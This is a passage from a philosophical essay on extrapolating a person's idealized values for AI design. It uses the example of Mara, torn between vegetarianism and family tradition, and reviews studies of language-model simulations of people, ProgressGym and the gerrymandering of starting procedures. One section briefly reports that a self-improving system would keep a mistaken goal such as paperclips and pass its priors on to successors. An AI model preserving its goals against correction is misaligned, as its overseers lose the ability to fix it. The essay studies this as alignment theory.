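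The same problem affects judgments about willpower, which the inner-agent model relies on. In another experiment, an assassin named John decides what to do and then acts against his decision. In one version he has decided to quit, but the money tempts him to kill again. In the other he has decided to go on killing, but a feeling that it is wrong stops him. People tend to see much more weakness of will when he gives in to the bad motive than when he gives in to the good one. Even among the strongest misanthropes, ratings of the two versions differed by nearly four points on a seven-point scale. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) attributes differences like this to beliefs about the true self. Such beliefs could also explain why Mara's vegetarian friend and traditional uncle would disagree about which of her meals was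 the lapse.

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. What people attribute to it depends on what they value, and they keep believing that someone is good deep down regardless of the evidence. This doesn't quite prove that there is no true self, since people also misjudge distances, which are real. But we can correct a bad guess about a distance with a tape measure, and nobody has proposed a comparable way to check a guess about Mara's true self.

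### From observers to designers

None of these experiments tested people who build AI systems, so we can only infer that designers would respond as the participants did. Designers might respond differently because they would have months to argue, while the participants read a few lines about a stranger and answered on the spot. Designers might also adopt a formal rule, such as Frankfurt's, that leaves less room for their sympathies.

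The inference still seems reasonable to me. The tendency appears among liberals, conservatives and misanthropes. People also show something like it when thinking about nations, rock bands and academic conferences, so it doesn't seem to require fondness for the person. A formal rule wouldn't remove it entirely, because designers would choose between rules partly by checking whether they give sensible answers in cases like Fred's, and what designers find sensible depends on their values.

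This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a vegetarian designer reviews two simulations of Mara's reflection. In one, Mara gives up meat, and in the other, she becomes comfortable eating it. According to Strohminger and colleagues, people tend to see changes they consider good as discoveries of what was already there. The designer may sincerely believe that the first Mara has discovered what she always valued and that the second has rationalized eating meat. If the designer then tunes the model to produce more runs like the first, she will think she is correcting an error.

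To estimate roughly how much this might matter, suppose designers set α using the ratings in the political study, with the liberal change standing in for conscience and the conservative one for loyalty. Dividing the rating for the liberal change by the sum of both ratings gives α = 0.56 for liberal raters and 0.46 for conservative raters. Both are above 0.43, so both groups would have Mara give up meat. If her two motives were equally strong, the sign would change at 0.5 and the groups would disagree. Real designers wouldn't set weights this way, but the example suggests that a bias of this size matters mainly for people who are closely divided, who are also the people for whom an extrapolation is most useful.

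### Letting the person decide

An obvious reply is that Mara should decide for herself which of her motives count. Yudkowsky's formula includes this idea by counting only the desires that a person would want included in their volition. The question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" therefore comes before the question of what kind of AI Fred would want. This works well for many desires. If Mara sometimes feels an urge to take food from a stranger's plate, no part of her would want a powerful system to act on it.

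It works less well when her motives lead her to different answers about which of them should count. A furious Fred may want his hatred included because he thinks Steve deserves it, while a calmer Fred would leave it out. If the system asks Mara for α on the evening after she watches a documentary about pigs, she may say 0.7, which gives a verdict of +0.38. If it asks her at her grandmother's table, she may say 0.3, which gives −0.18.

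Even if the designer gives her a questionnaire at a quiet moment, I doubt that this is neutral, because a questionnaire favors motives that are easy to put into words. A principle about animal suffering is much easier to write down than what Sundays mean to her. Her loyalty may be clearest to her when she is sitting at the table.

Asking both sides at once doesn't settle it either. Suppose Mara's conscience would set α at 1 and her loyalty would set it at 0, and the system weights their answers by the current α. The result is α·1 + (1 − α)·0 = α, so Mara appears to endorse whatever weight the designer started with.

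Real people are usually less stubborn than this. When Mara answers out of loyalty to tradition, she may still concede that animals matter, which makes her answer informative. But a system that averages her answers then favors the motive on which she compromises less. If she would accept α = 0.4 out of loyalty but still insists on 1 out of conscience, the system gets 0.7.

The system could ask an extrapolated Mara, who has had time to think, but it would first have to decide how her motives will influence that thinking. This is presumably why Yudkowsky has the system ask about Fred's desires first, though the Fred who answers is still divided.

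Frankfurt's idea of a decisive commitment is more convincing when the real Mara makes the commitment than when someone forecasts that she would, because a forecast doesn't commit her to anything. If she sides with her conscience, tells her family and cooks differently for a year, she not only reports which motive was hers all along but also makes it more fully hers. She can also change her mind if it goes badly.

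## Language models as the stand-in for the person

The formulas so far contain numbers that a designer has to choose, such as w for how far a consideration moves Mara and α for how much her conscience counts. With a language model, the designer doesn't have to choose any such numbers. They can give the model an interview with Mara, tell it to answer as she would, and ask what she would think about meat after a year of reflection. The model will produce a fluent answer in her voice, with reasons.

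The model still responds to some arguments more than others and gives some of Mara's motives more weight. Those tendencies come from its training text, from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), from the wording of the prompt and from the settings that control how it picks words. Nobody stated them as claims about Mara. Someone who writes out a theory at least has to face the difficult questions. De Font-Reaulx's theory of connected values raises the question of what to do about someone who smokes because he wrongly thinks it harmless, and de Font-Reaulx openly leaves it unanswered. When a language model simulates the same smoker, its output will imply one answer or the other, and the designer may never notice.

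### Asking modeled people to rate futures

The idea of consulting simulated people is older than today's language models. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work between two systems. One only observes people talking with simple assistants and builds models of them. The other chooses actions by asking each modeled person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. A modeled person can rate the same future differently on different runs, so the system takes a probability-weighted average of each person's ratings, then averages across people.

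If Mara's future self did the rating, the system could score well by altering her until she was easy to please. Hibbard therefore has a model of the present Mara explore a simulation of the future and rate what she finds. The model only reacts to the simulation, so any change in values comes from the real Mara. Hibbard also wants the system to relearn people's values regularly, since we would not want our world run on the prejudices of past centuries.

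Her reaction still depends on what she looks at first and how vividly the system shows it. Hibbard acknowledges that quick and considered values can conflict and that recent experience sways people, but he expects an average over many people to filter out these inconsistencies. Averaging should work for random errors, but it won't remove an error that most people share, such as caring more about one animal they can see than about a million out of sight.

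### From an interview to a verdict

Suppose a designer wants to go further and use current tools to predict what Mara would conclude after a year of reflection. The designer starts by interviewing her. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and views on social issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The choice of which self to model begins with these follow-up questions. If the interviewer asks more about Mara's childhood, the transcript will be full of Sundays, and if it asks more about her views on farming, the transcript will be full of animals.

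Next, the transcript goes into a prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) prints one such prompt, which describes a survey participant by traits such as age and religion, lists any earlier answers, and tells the model to respond as this specific person. It also includes the instruction "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". This is sensible for a survey, where a vague answer is of little use. But Mara is torn, and the instruction makes the model pick a side for her when hedging might be the most faithful response.

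The amount of personal detail in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had a model answer policy questions as 640 invented Koreans. On a question about climate technology, the model chose the first of two positions 12% of the time when the prompt included a full life description, 76% with only demographic facts, and 100% with no persona. In the national survey, 51% of respondents chose that position.

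The designer then has to simulate the year. The obvious method is to show the model one consideration at a time, in an order someone has to choose, and have it write down Mara's thoughts, which are added to the prompt before the next consideration. How easily the simulated Mara changes her mind can depend on whether the prompt repeats her opinion. Jang and colleagues had six simulated people hold a three-round discussion, and about half of them changed sides when the prompt did not mention their starting position. Adding a single line that restated it led to far fewer changes in all six language models tested.

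The simulated people's own earlier statements caused this. When the researchers hid those statements from a person before asking for their opinion again, the opinion shifted again, but hiding an ally's statements had no such effect. A simulated Mara who keeps a diary would therefore be harder to persuade than one who doesn't. Some of this may be realistic, since giving reasons also strengthened people's altered opinions in the choice-blindness experiments. But a designer who adds the diary for convenience also makes Mara more stubborn, without having measured how stubborn any real person is.

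Finally, someone has to turn the simulated thought into a verdict, which can depend on the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so a hundred simulated years would all read much the same. Yudkowsky's spread would then be close to zero, even if half the runs at a higher temperature ended the other way. Raising the temperature reveals this variation, but the share of runs in which Mara gives up meat can't be read as the real Mara's chance of doing so. It reflects the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which may not match how unpredictable she is.

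### How closely the stand-ins match people

Park and colleagues have since rerun their simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, after withholding each person's answer to the question being tested.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
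| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which would give the best simulation 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The best simulation is still substantially more accurate than one based on demographic facts, which shows that the model uses what people tell it.

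The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the language model had to rely mostly on what it had learned about people in general. Deleting 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Richer information didn't help with games where participants could win or lose real money. No simulation predicted people's choices better than the sample average did, and the simulated players stuck too closely to the choices that earned them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without capturing how they act on them. If so, a stand-in built from an interview with Mara will tend to give more weight to the principles she talks about than to what she does at lunch.

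Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report much weaker results. A *digital twin* is a language model given extensive data about one person, in this case answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, they compared each person's responses with the twin's. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the response scale. The twins scored 0.748, while the same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

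The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between their answers and people's was still weak, at 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone.

Peng and colleagues describe the language model as a prior that the personal data should update. On average, a twin's answer was 0.175 of the scale away from the answer the model gave with no personal data, and 0.252 away from the real person's answer. So even with 500 of a person's answers to draw on, the twins were closer to the model's default than to the people they stood for. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

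The two studies' results differ partly because they used different tests. Park and colleagues used survey answers and interviews to predict other survey answers. Simulations built from both sources matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues asked participants to complete entirely new studies. The researchers mostly used an older model, but replacing it with newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve on their best result. Value extrapolation looks more like the second test, because a year of ideal reflection is further from anything in Mara's data than a new survey question is.

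Uneven accuracy across groups may be the easier problem to solve. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. When Park and colleagues combined interviews with surveys, the accuracy gaps by education and income were less than three percentage points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. But those simulations had only 87% of the normal variation in answers, and they tied attitudes too closely to ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.26 among real participants. If Mara is a liberal, her stand-in will probably rely too heavily on that to predict her views on meat.

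### Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

Predicting reflection takes more than matching people's present answers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. The researchers then had six language models predict each person's second answer from a description of the person, their first answer and the same comments.

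Five of the six models showed no detectable overall lean in either direction. Their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 of a step on a five-step scale, and the sixth model's was 0.90. All six needed the person's actual first answer to predict the second. When they had to guess the first answer from demographic and personality data, their predictions of both answers failed.

Real people also kept their opinion more often than the simulated people did, but moved further when they changed it. The simulated people drifted toward neutral. This difference could matter a great deal over a year. Suppose considerations for and against meat reach Mara at random, and her stand-in moves a tenth of the way toward each one. On a scale from −1 to +1, it will nearly always end up within about 0.5 of neutral. If the real Mara ignores nine considerations in ten and is completely won over by the other one,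 she moves by the same amount on average but always ends up at one extreme or the other. This example exaggerates the difference that Pohl and colleagues found, but it shows that a model can match a person's average persuadability and still get their verdict wrong.

People also disagreed about which comments were convincing, while the models ranked them much more uniformly and failed to match people's rankings. The models' rankings depended more on the comment than on the reader. The personal descriptions should have corrected this, but they had no consistent effect on accuracy. Mara's stand-in would then rate a slaughterhouse film about as moving as anyone else's stand-in would.

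Errors can then accumulate, because each simulated opinion becomes the starting point for the next. Pohl and colleagues call this *simulation drift*. Even if the designer enters Mara's real opinion on the first day, the second day starts from a simulated one.

In the discussions run by Jang and colleagues, groups drifted to nearly the same position on six of seven questions, whether they had all started on one side, all started on the other, or been evenly split. That position was on the side most of the simulated people had chosen when surveyed, and on five of the seven questions the real population lay outside the range of the groups' final positions. A designer might take this convergence as a sign that Mara's verdict is robust, since she would reach it wherever she started and perhaps in whatever order she met the arguments. The convergence could equally come from the model's default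 opinion pulling every simulated person toward it.

Jang and colleagues also ran versions in which the simulated people could see only their own statements. In five of the six language models, the groups ended up with almost the same views as after a discussion, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on hearing anyone else's arguments. Reading the transcripts wouldn't settle whether arguments had changed the simulated people's views, since judges rated the monologues at least as highly as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Simulations built from the records of 498 people surveyed for a South Korean deliberative poll also failed to reproduce how that poll's participants changed their minds.

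### What fine-tuning changes

One response is to train the model on human behavior. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual responses to experiments, was 26% better than its base model at matching the distribution of answers in studies it had not seen. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama fine-tuned in the same way on cognitive experiments. But the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT. This may be because Centaur is based on an older Llama model, or because the questions were in an unfamiliar format. In any case, training a model on how people behave in general doesn't guarantee a better imitation of one person.

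Park and colleagues give the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's assumptions about human nature. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and responses. Its accuracy on the social survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than any simulation without such training. In the money games, though, its simulated people went from too calculating to too generous, and it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. A designer who looked only at the survey scores would have missed this change in how the model represented human motives.

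The training that turns a language model into a polite assistant may also shift the result. Compared with the people they imitated, the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were more trusting of others, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly. Peng and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from the training text, from human feedback during training or from the model's standing instructions.

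A designer might welcome some of these distortions, because extrapolation is supposed to produce a better-informed Mara. But the model adds trust in hiring algorithms along with the knowledge, and nobody decided that a wiser Mara would have either. Fine-tuning on ordinary behavior counteracts these distortions, but could bring back the order effects and lapses the designer hoped to remove. Fine-tuning cannot directly target the results of ideal reflection, because no dataset records what people concluded after fifty years of it.

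### Projecting values from the past

Fine-tuning can also make a model stand in for people from another time. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted AI systems to anticipate moral progress instead of locking in present values. Their method extends a historical trend rather than simulating reflection.

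Each century's model answers the same questionnaire, choosing between two responses to every question. The procedure records the choice as +1 or −1, fits a curve to the most recent centuries and reads off a future value. It then trains an AI system on the predicted preferences, giving more weight to larger values. The curve is a polynomial of degree M through the last M + 1 points. For the next century, the predictions are:

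- M = 0: v(n+1) = v(n)
- M = 1: v(n+1) = 2v(n) − v(n−1)
- M = 2: v(n+1) = 3v(n) − 3v(n−1) + v(n−2)

Here v(n) is the answer in the current century. With M = 0, values stay as they are. With M = 1, they keep changing at their latest speed, and with M = 2, that speed also changes at a steady rate.

Suppose people deny that slavery is wrong in one century (−1) and accept that it is wrong in the next two (+1, +1). Both M = 0 and M = 1 predict +1 from then on. With M = 2, the procedure also extrapolates the slowdown in the movement toward +1, so it predicts −1 for the next century and −5 for the one after. It would train the AI system to approve of slavery, with five times the normal weight. Nobody who chose M = 2 would have intended this, but the data don't show which degree is correct.

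The experiments don't settle it either. On the test of predicting later values, a method that simply followed the values of the day scored highest, at 31.7, while the best score with M = 2 was 30.1. Under a different training method M = 2 did better, 29.5 compared with 23.3. The straight-line version was never the best, and Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory. They also report that the century models reflect historical values only to a limited degree. The texts are overwhelmingly English, and each model began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern writing.

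Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because they don't specify in advance which direction counts as progress. But their prediction test gives higher scores to predictions closer to the values of later centuries, so whatever people came to believe counts as the correct prediction. Applying this to Mara would mean assuming that, on reflection, she would come to believe what society will come to believe through a combination of migration, war, advertising and argument. A fixed questionnaire also can't easily cover ideas nobody has had yet. A medieval questionnaire about animals, for example, would not have included a question about factory farms. Qiu and colleagues consider this a basic problem for learning moral progress from data.

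### The case for using them anyway

Despite these faults, language models contain far more information about people than any written theory. A rule that habits lose their force once someone has examined them might take up one line of a program. A language model's training text includes memoirs, quarrels, letters of apology and advice columns, and probably many accounts of people who gave up meat and had to tell their grandmothers. Such a model can recognize that Mara's Sundays are about her grandfather even if no designer wrote a rule about grandfathers.

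Park and colleagues' results support this. Their simulations using interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of answers without training on how others had answered the same questions. A conventional statistical model with that training matched 72.6%. The errors can also be measured, and adding interviews and surveys to demographic facts roughly halved seven of the eight distortions the researchers examined.

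Hibbard makes the general argument by comparing values to languages. Translation programs based on linguists' rules did poorly because languages have too many special cases, and programs that learned from huge amounts of usage overtook them. The comparison works well for everyday preferences but less well for reflective conclusions, because translators can check a program's output against a competent human translation, and there is no comparable record of where Mara's reflection should end. De Font-Reaulx adds that statistical learning struggles with highly personal situations and unprecedented outcomes. Written testimony about reflection is also selective, since someone who thinks hard about eating meat and continues has less reason to write about it than someone who stops.

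Jang and colleagues propose a more modest use of simulated discussions, to find arguments and perspectives without treating the outcome as the public's opinion. During a discussion, their simulated people nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Used this way, a model could suggest to the real Mara that her family might come on Sundays for lentils, and she could ask them.

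## Whether the starting model corrects itself, and how it could favor its builders

The real Mara can ignore a language model's bad suggestion, such as lentils, but she can't ignore a system that has already simulated fifty years of her thinking and acted on the result. Something else has to catch that system's mistakes, and in CEV the extrapolated people do this. The builders' procedure is only a first draft, used mainly to find out what people would want to replace it with.

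I think the best reply to the worry about hidden priors is that the starting model could correct itself. A designer has to guess how easily a film moves Mara and how much her conscience counts. But if people would reject those guesses on reflection, running the model could reveal this and lead to their removal.

### A procedure that asks for its replacement

Yudkowsky says the programmers should try to get the first extrapolation procedure exactly right, but they don't have to succeed. It only has to work well enough to answer one very hard question, which is what procedure people would want for extrapolating their wishes. He also puts the question more broadly, asking for a piece of code that humanity wants to run, and the answer might not be an extrapolation procedure or any kind of AI. He compares the first procedure to an AI just smart enough to improve its own code, which programmers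 can tinker with for years before it rewrites itself completely.

He also tries to keep the first draft from blocking its own replacement. He rejects starting with a procedure that gives each individual their own wish, because separate wishes could not change the rules for how they interact, whereas a collective procedure could replace itself with an individual one. He dropped his early rules about compromise for a similar reason, since it is hard to get rid of compromise if everyone has to compromise on how to do it.

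A psychological model can also make its own replacement less likely. If a designer makes the simulated Mara very hard to persuade, she will hardly respond to the argument that she is too hard to persuade, so she is unlikely to ask for a more open-minded successor.

### Two rules for revising a weight

Let α again be the weight on Mara's conscience, with the rest on her loyalty to her family's tradition. The verdict is 1.4α − 0.6, so she gives up meat if α is above about 0.43. In each round of revision, the system asks the extrapolated Mara what α should be and uses her answer in the next round. In the earlier version, each motive favored only itself, so her answer was always the current α and revision changed nothing.

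Suppose instead that each round turns α into 0.5α + 0.35. This averages the current weight with 0.7, so each round halves the distance to 0.7. Every starting weight, even 0 or 1, approaches 0.7, and after ten rounds the designer's first guess has almost no effect. The reply works in this case because each round brings in something that doesn't depend on the current weight.

Another rule turns α into 3α² − 2α³. A designer could arrive at it innocently. Suppose the system simulates Mara three times to reduce the effect of chance, and each time she sides with her conscience with probability α. The probability that she does so at least twice is 3α² − 2α³, and the system uses this as the new weight.

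| Rounds completed | Averaging, from 0.45 | Averaging, from 0.55 | Majority, from 0.45 | Majority, from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 8 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Before any revision, both designers would have had Mara give up meat, with verdicts of +0.03 and +0.17. Revision under the majority rule moves the verdicts to −0.60 and +0.80, turning a small difference between the designers into the largest one possible. The rough weights in the last example about the true self, 0.56 for liberal raters and 0.46 for conservative raters, would also end up at opposite extremes.

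Yudkowsky concedes that something like this could happen. He writes that satisfactory starting definitions of volition may all lead to essentially the same place, or may fall into "different self-consistent attractors" (endpoints that a process moves toward from a range of starting points). He suggests that the system could survey the possible starting and final procedures to see whether one stands out to the philosophers we might become. If several endpoints are each best by their own standards, he doesn't much mind which one we reach, as long as it is a nice place to live.

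That attitude is reasonable if all the endpoints are good. Mara could probably live well with either diet. The choice matters more for the animals, and if she reaches an endpoint where her conscience has no weight, she will still approve of it.

Convergence doesn't show that the common endpoint is right, either. The 0.7 in the averaging rule came from the psychological model, and if the designer had used 0.3 instead, the process would converge just as reliably to 0.3. Small errors in the rule can also build up. If each round turns α into 0.9α + 0.07, the endpoint is again 0.7 and Mara gives up meat. With 0.9α + 0.04, the endpoint is 0.4 and she keeps eating it. For the same starting α, the two rules differ by only 0.03 in any one round, which would be very hard to detect in an experiment.

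Chance errors also matter. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that a process that stops at the first stable state can stop too early. Its example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom, which is hard but becomes much easier if she drops one of the values completely. Similarly, if a chance error in an early round removed Mara's loyalty from the model, the later rounds would go smoothly, because nothing left in the model would count against the loss. A designer waiting for the answer to stabilize would see it do so despite the error.

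### Errors that survive revision

Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016) helps explain which errors a self-improving system would fix. A system that has trouble understanding general relativity will probably correct this as its understanding of the world improves. If it wants paperclips instead of a flourishing world, it won't correct that, because changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would kill people after taking it.

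The same goes for some things that look more like beliefs than values. By default, a system that reasons from a particular prior passes that prior on to its successors, updated on the evidence so far. Yudkowsky thinks some decision methods also preserve themselves in this way. A mistake in such a prior or decision method would not disappear just because the system became more capable.

A capable system could study other people and correct many of its predictive assumptions about Mara, such as how long a slaughterhouse film would trouble her. Its normative assumptions are more likely to go uncorrected. For example, it might test a proposed weight for her conscience by checking whether the resulting Mara makes good decisions. If it uses the current weight to judge which decisions are good, the current weight will usually pass.

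Some predictive assumptions may also persist. Nobody has data on what Mara would think after fifty years of ideal reflection, so the system's prior about those years could remain through many rounds of otherwise excellent learning. Correcting it would require evidence about long reflection, and more intelligence could help the system make better use of whatever evidence exists.

*Dialogue*, a discussion of whether there is a natural concept of good, includes a more optimistic view. One participant now believes that the most efficient way for a system to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them. If so, a capable system might learn what people mean by "reflecting well", including many things its designers forgot to specify. That would give revision a much better starting point. But I doubt that coherence would be enough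 to choose between Mara's motives, since she could become more coherent by dropping either one.

### The circularity objection

CEV lets people's own wishes determine how the system extrapolates those wishes. The wishes that determine this could be the ones people have now or the ones they would have after idealization, and both options have a problem.

If people's present wishes decide how they ought to reflect, nobody can be mistaken about it. A young man who wanted to settle all his beliefs at twenty and never hear another argument would get his wish. Mara might also approve of a method in the abstract and then learn that it would lead her to give up Sundays with her family. She could reasonably count this against the method, but a system that had fixed the method by her earlier approval would have to ignore her objection.

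If idealized wishes decide, someone must first choose the idealization that produces them. This is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help much, since readers of the egoist novel would also approve of theirs.

A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly argues that humans could design a utopia for dogs that removed their instinct for dominance, and that the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterward. The commenter suspects that people, too, would be permanently content with any of a vast number of futures. Another commenter replies that not complaining about a future afterward is different from willingly choosing it.

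Yudkowsky agrees that you can't ask what definition of a made-up word like "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. His answer to the circle is to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. The wiser self that this definition describes can then choose a second definition, and so on. He compares the extrapolation to climbing a mountain, which has to start in the foothills with the present self because it can't be lifted up by the self at the summit.

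This breaks the circle, because each step uses a standard that the previous step supplied. But the result may now depend on where the procedure starts. The rules for revising α also work one step at a time, and under the majority rule the starting point decided everything. Someone also has to define "knew more" and "thought faster" before the first step.

A defender can hope that further reflection would bring the different paths together, but it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. If ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years and check one another's reasoning, a hundred copies could check it more thoroughly. It is sensible to stop when more checking no longer changes the answer, but this doesn't ensure that the paths meet. The majority rule also reaches a point where more checking changes nothing, and that point is different when it starts from 0.45 than when it starts from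 0.55.

Someone with settled values could lose something by deferring to such a process. Mara's vegetarian friend has firm convictions about animals, and if reasonable procedures don't converge, she could give up something she cares about deeply for a result that another procedure would have reversed. Some people think that a person loses nothing by deferring, because she learns what she really values if the procedures converge, and no outcome was better than any other if they don't. That argument may be fair for someone with few settled values.

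I think the most convincing answer is to extend the cautious policy for order effects to starting points, so that the system acts only on what the plausible endpoints share. This policy could rule out many bad futures without identifying one correct idealization, though it would give much less guidance about Mara's Sundays. Designers would still have to decide which starting points were plausible enough to include.

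### Gerrymandering

If starting choices can survive revision, the people who make them have an influence that nobody else has. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky insists that well-meaning builders have the system look for the code with the most coherent support across humanity's possible reflective equilibria, then overwrite itself with that code, rather than programming in their personal values. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that even a "very meta" love is still a love, since the builder has chosen what the AI will care about, and that many people may not be grateful for it. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie into equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

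Both seem right to me. Handing the decision to everyone is much fairer than keeping it, but there are many ways to hand it over, and some may suit the builder better than others. Yudkowsky says that if the first procedure turns out badly, the builders may switch it off and try another design, but they must not steer it. If they instead search through acceptable designs for one that suits them especially well, he calls it gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor a party.

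He would allow "at least three tries". He counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of three equally likely options takes log₂ 3 bits. He warns strongly against going through sixteen designs, since a builder whose first attempt fails should rethink the whole strategy.

It is easy to reach sixteen. Suppose Mara's designer has to make four choices with two defensible options each:

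- whether early or late considerations count for more
- whether vivid footage gets full weight or a discount
- whether a questionnaire or her behavior sets the weight on conscience
- whether the simulated Mara keeps a diary of her opinions

These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 designs, and picking one of them takes 4 bits. If the designs' value to the builder follows a bell curve, and each design is independent of the others, the best of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations better for her than a typical design, and the best of sixteen about 1.77 better. Suppose the builder wants Mara to give up meat, and each design has a 20% chance of giving that answer. The chance that at least one design gives it is 49% with three designs and 97% with sixteen.

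Real designs overlap, so their results aren't independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the advantage of the best of sixteen falls to about 1.25 standard deviations. But overlap can also make the search easier. Suppose each of the four choices moves the result by the same amount, regardless of the others. The builder can run one design, change each choice separately to see whether it helps, and combine the changes that do. After five runs, she knows which of the sixteen is best, and it is two standard deviations above the average. Counting her runs would greatly understate how strongly she selected.

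The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a choice affects the outcome. Choosing between starting weights of 0.45 and 0.55 takes only one bit, but under the majority rule that choice fully determines Mara's verdict.

Yudkowsky would let a system try several plausible definitions of what humanity wants until it found one with a coherent answer. In his example, the system varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation. It would have to look only for coherence, search a small set of definitions, accept the first adequate result rather than the best one, and avoid forcing agreement where there is none. A Last Judge, who could only approve or reject the outcome, would check that the outcome made sense.

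These conditions prevent a builder from openly searching for her favorite answer, but she still chooses the small set. His suggestions for what to do if people's extrapolated wishes turn out badly show how much this choice could matter. They include extrapolating an idealized generic human with an initial push toward altruism, and extrapolating an imaginary civilization drawn from the nicest 1% or so of people. Someone would have to define "nice", and the definition would probably include the builders' friends.

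### Selection without bad intentions

A starting model can favor its builder even if the builder doesn't intend it to. In the example, the vegetarian designer who reviews simulations of Mara's reflection sincerely believes Mara is rationalizing in the runs where she ends up eating meat. Suppose half of all reasonable designs have Mara give up meat. The designer finds that result plausible and accepts those designs 90% of the time. When a design has Mara keep eating meat, the designer looks harder for a bug and accepts it only 40% of the time. After each rejection, the designer tries a new design.

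In 69% of cases (0.9 out of 0.9 + 0.4), she will end up with a design that has Mara give up meat. She needs about one and a half tries on average and no more than three 96% of the time, so she almost always stays within Yudkowsky's allowance. Even if every bug she finds is real, the process is biased because she looks harder for bugs in one kind of result.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in their own work. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect, where a standard test should produce a false positive 5% of the time. They let the simulated researchers make four common choices after seeing their data: which of two outcomes to report, whether to recruit more participants, whether to adjust for gender, and whether to drop one of three conditions. With all four choices available, the researchers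 could report an effect 61% of the time.

Simmons and his colleagues also ran real experiments and used this freedom to "show" that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger. They attributed such results to researchers wanting to find something and often having no clear rule for making these choices, rather than to dishonesty.

Mara's designer is in the same position, but mistakes are harder to catch. A finding that songs change people's ages is obviously wrong, and other laboratories can repeat an ordinary experiment. Nobody knows the right answer for Mara, so an unusual result doesn't stand out as a mistake, and another team with the same sympathies might repeat the same choices.

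### Whether philosophers rigged the idealization

Philosophers have accused one another of something similar. Enoch argues that people who ground value in our desires start with actual desires, notice that these give implausible answers, and then patch the theory by idealizing. According to Sobel, Enoch is willing to suppose that the patched theory gives all the right answers, but objects that this alone is no reason to believe it, because many different theories could be built to fit the same answers. Arthur Ripstein thinks there is no way to choose between idealizations without looking at their results.

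Sobel replies, using his ice cream example, that the purpose of idealizing is to show people what their options are really like. If Mara wants the roast only because she has a false picture of what it involves, then in a sense she doesn't want the roast as it really is. So a theorist can give her more information without checking what she will end up wanting. Researchers could run the ice cream tasting double-blind, so that nobody hoping for a particular flavor could influence the result.

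I think this reply refutes the claim that every idealization is rigged, because it gives designers a reason to correct Mara's false beliefs, whatever she then decides. But it leaves many choices open. Sobel himself notes that Bernard Williams required only that the idealized person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required an accurate imagination. Neither requirement settles how much Mara's conscience should count once she understands everything. Accuracy can't guide the designer on that question, so Ripstein's worry still applies to it.

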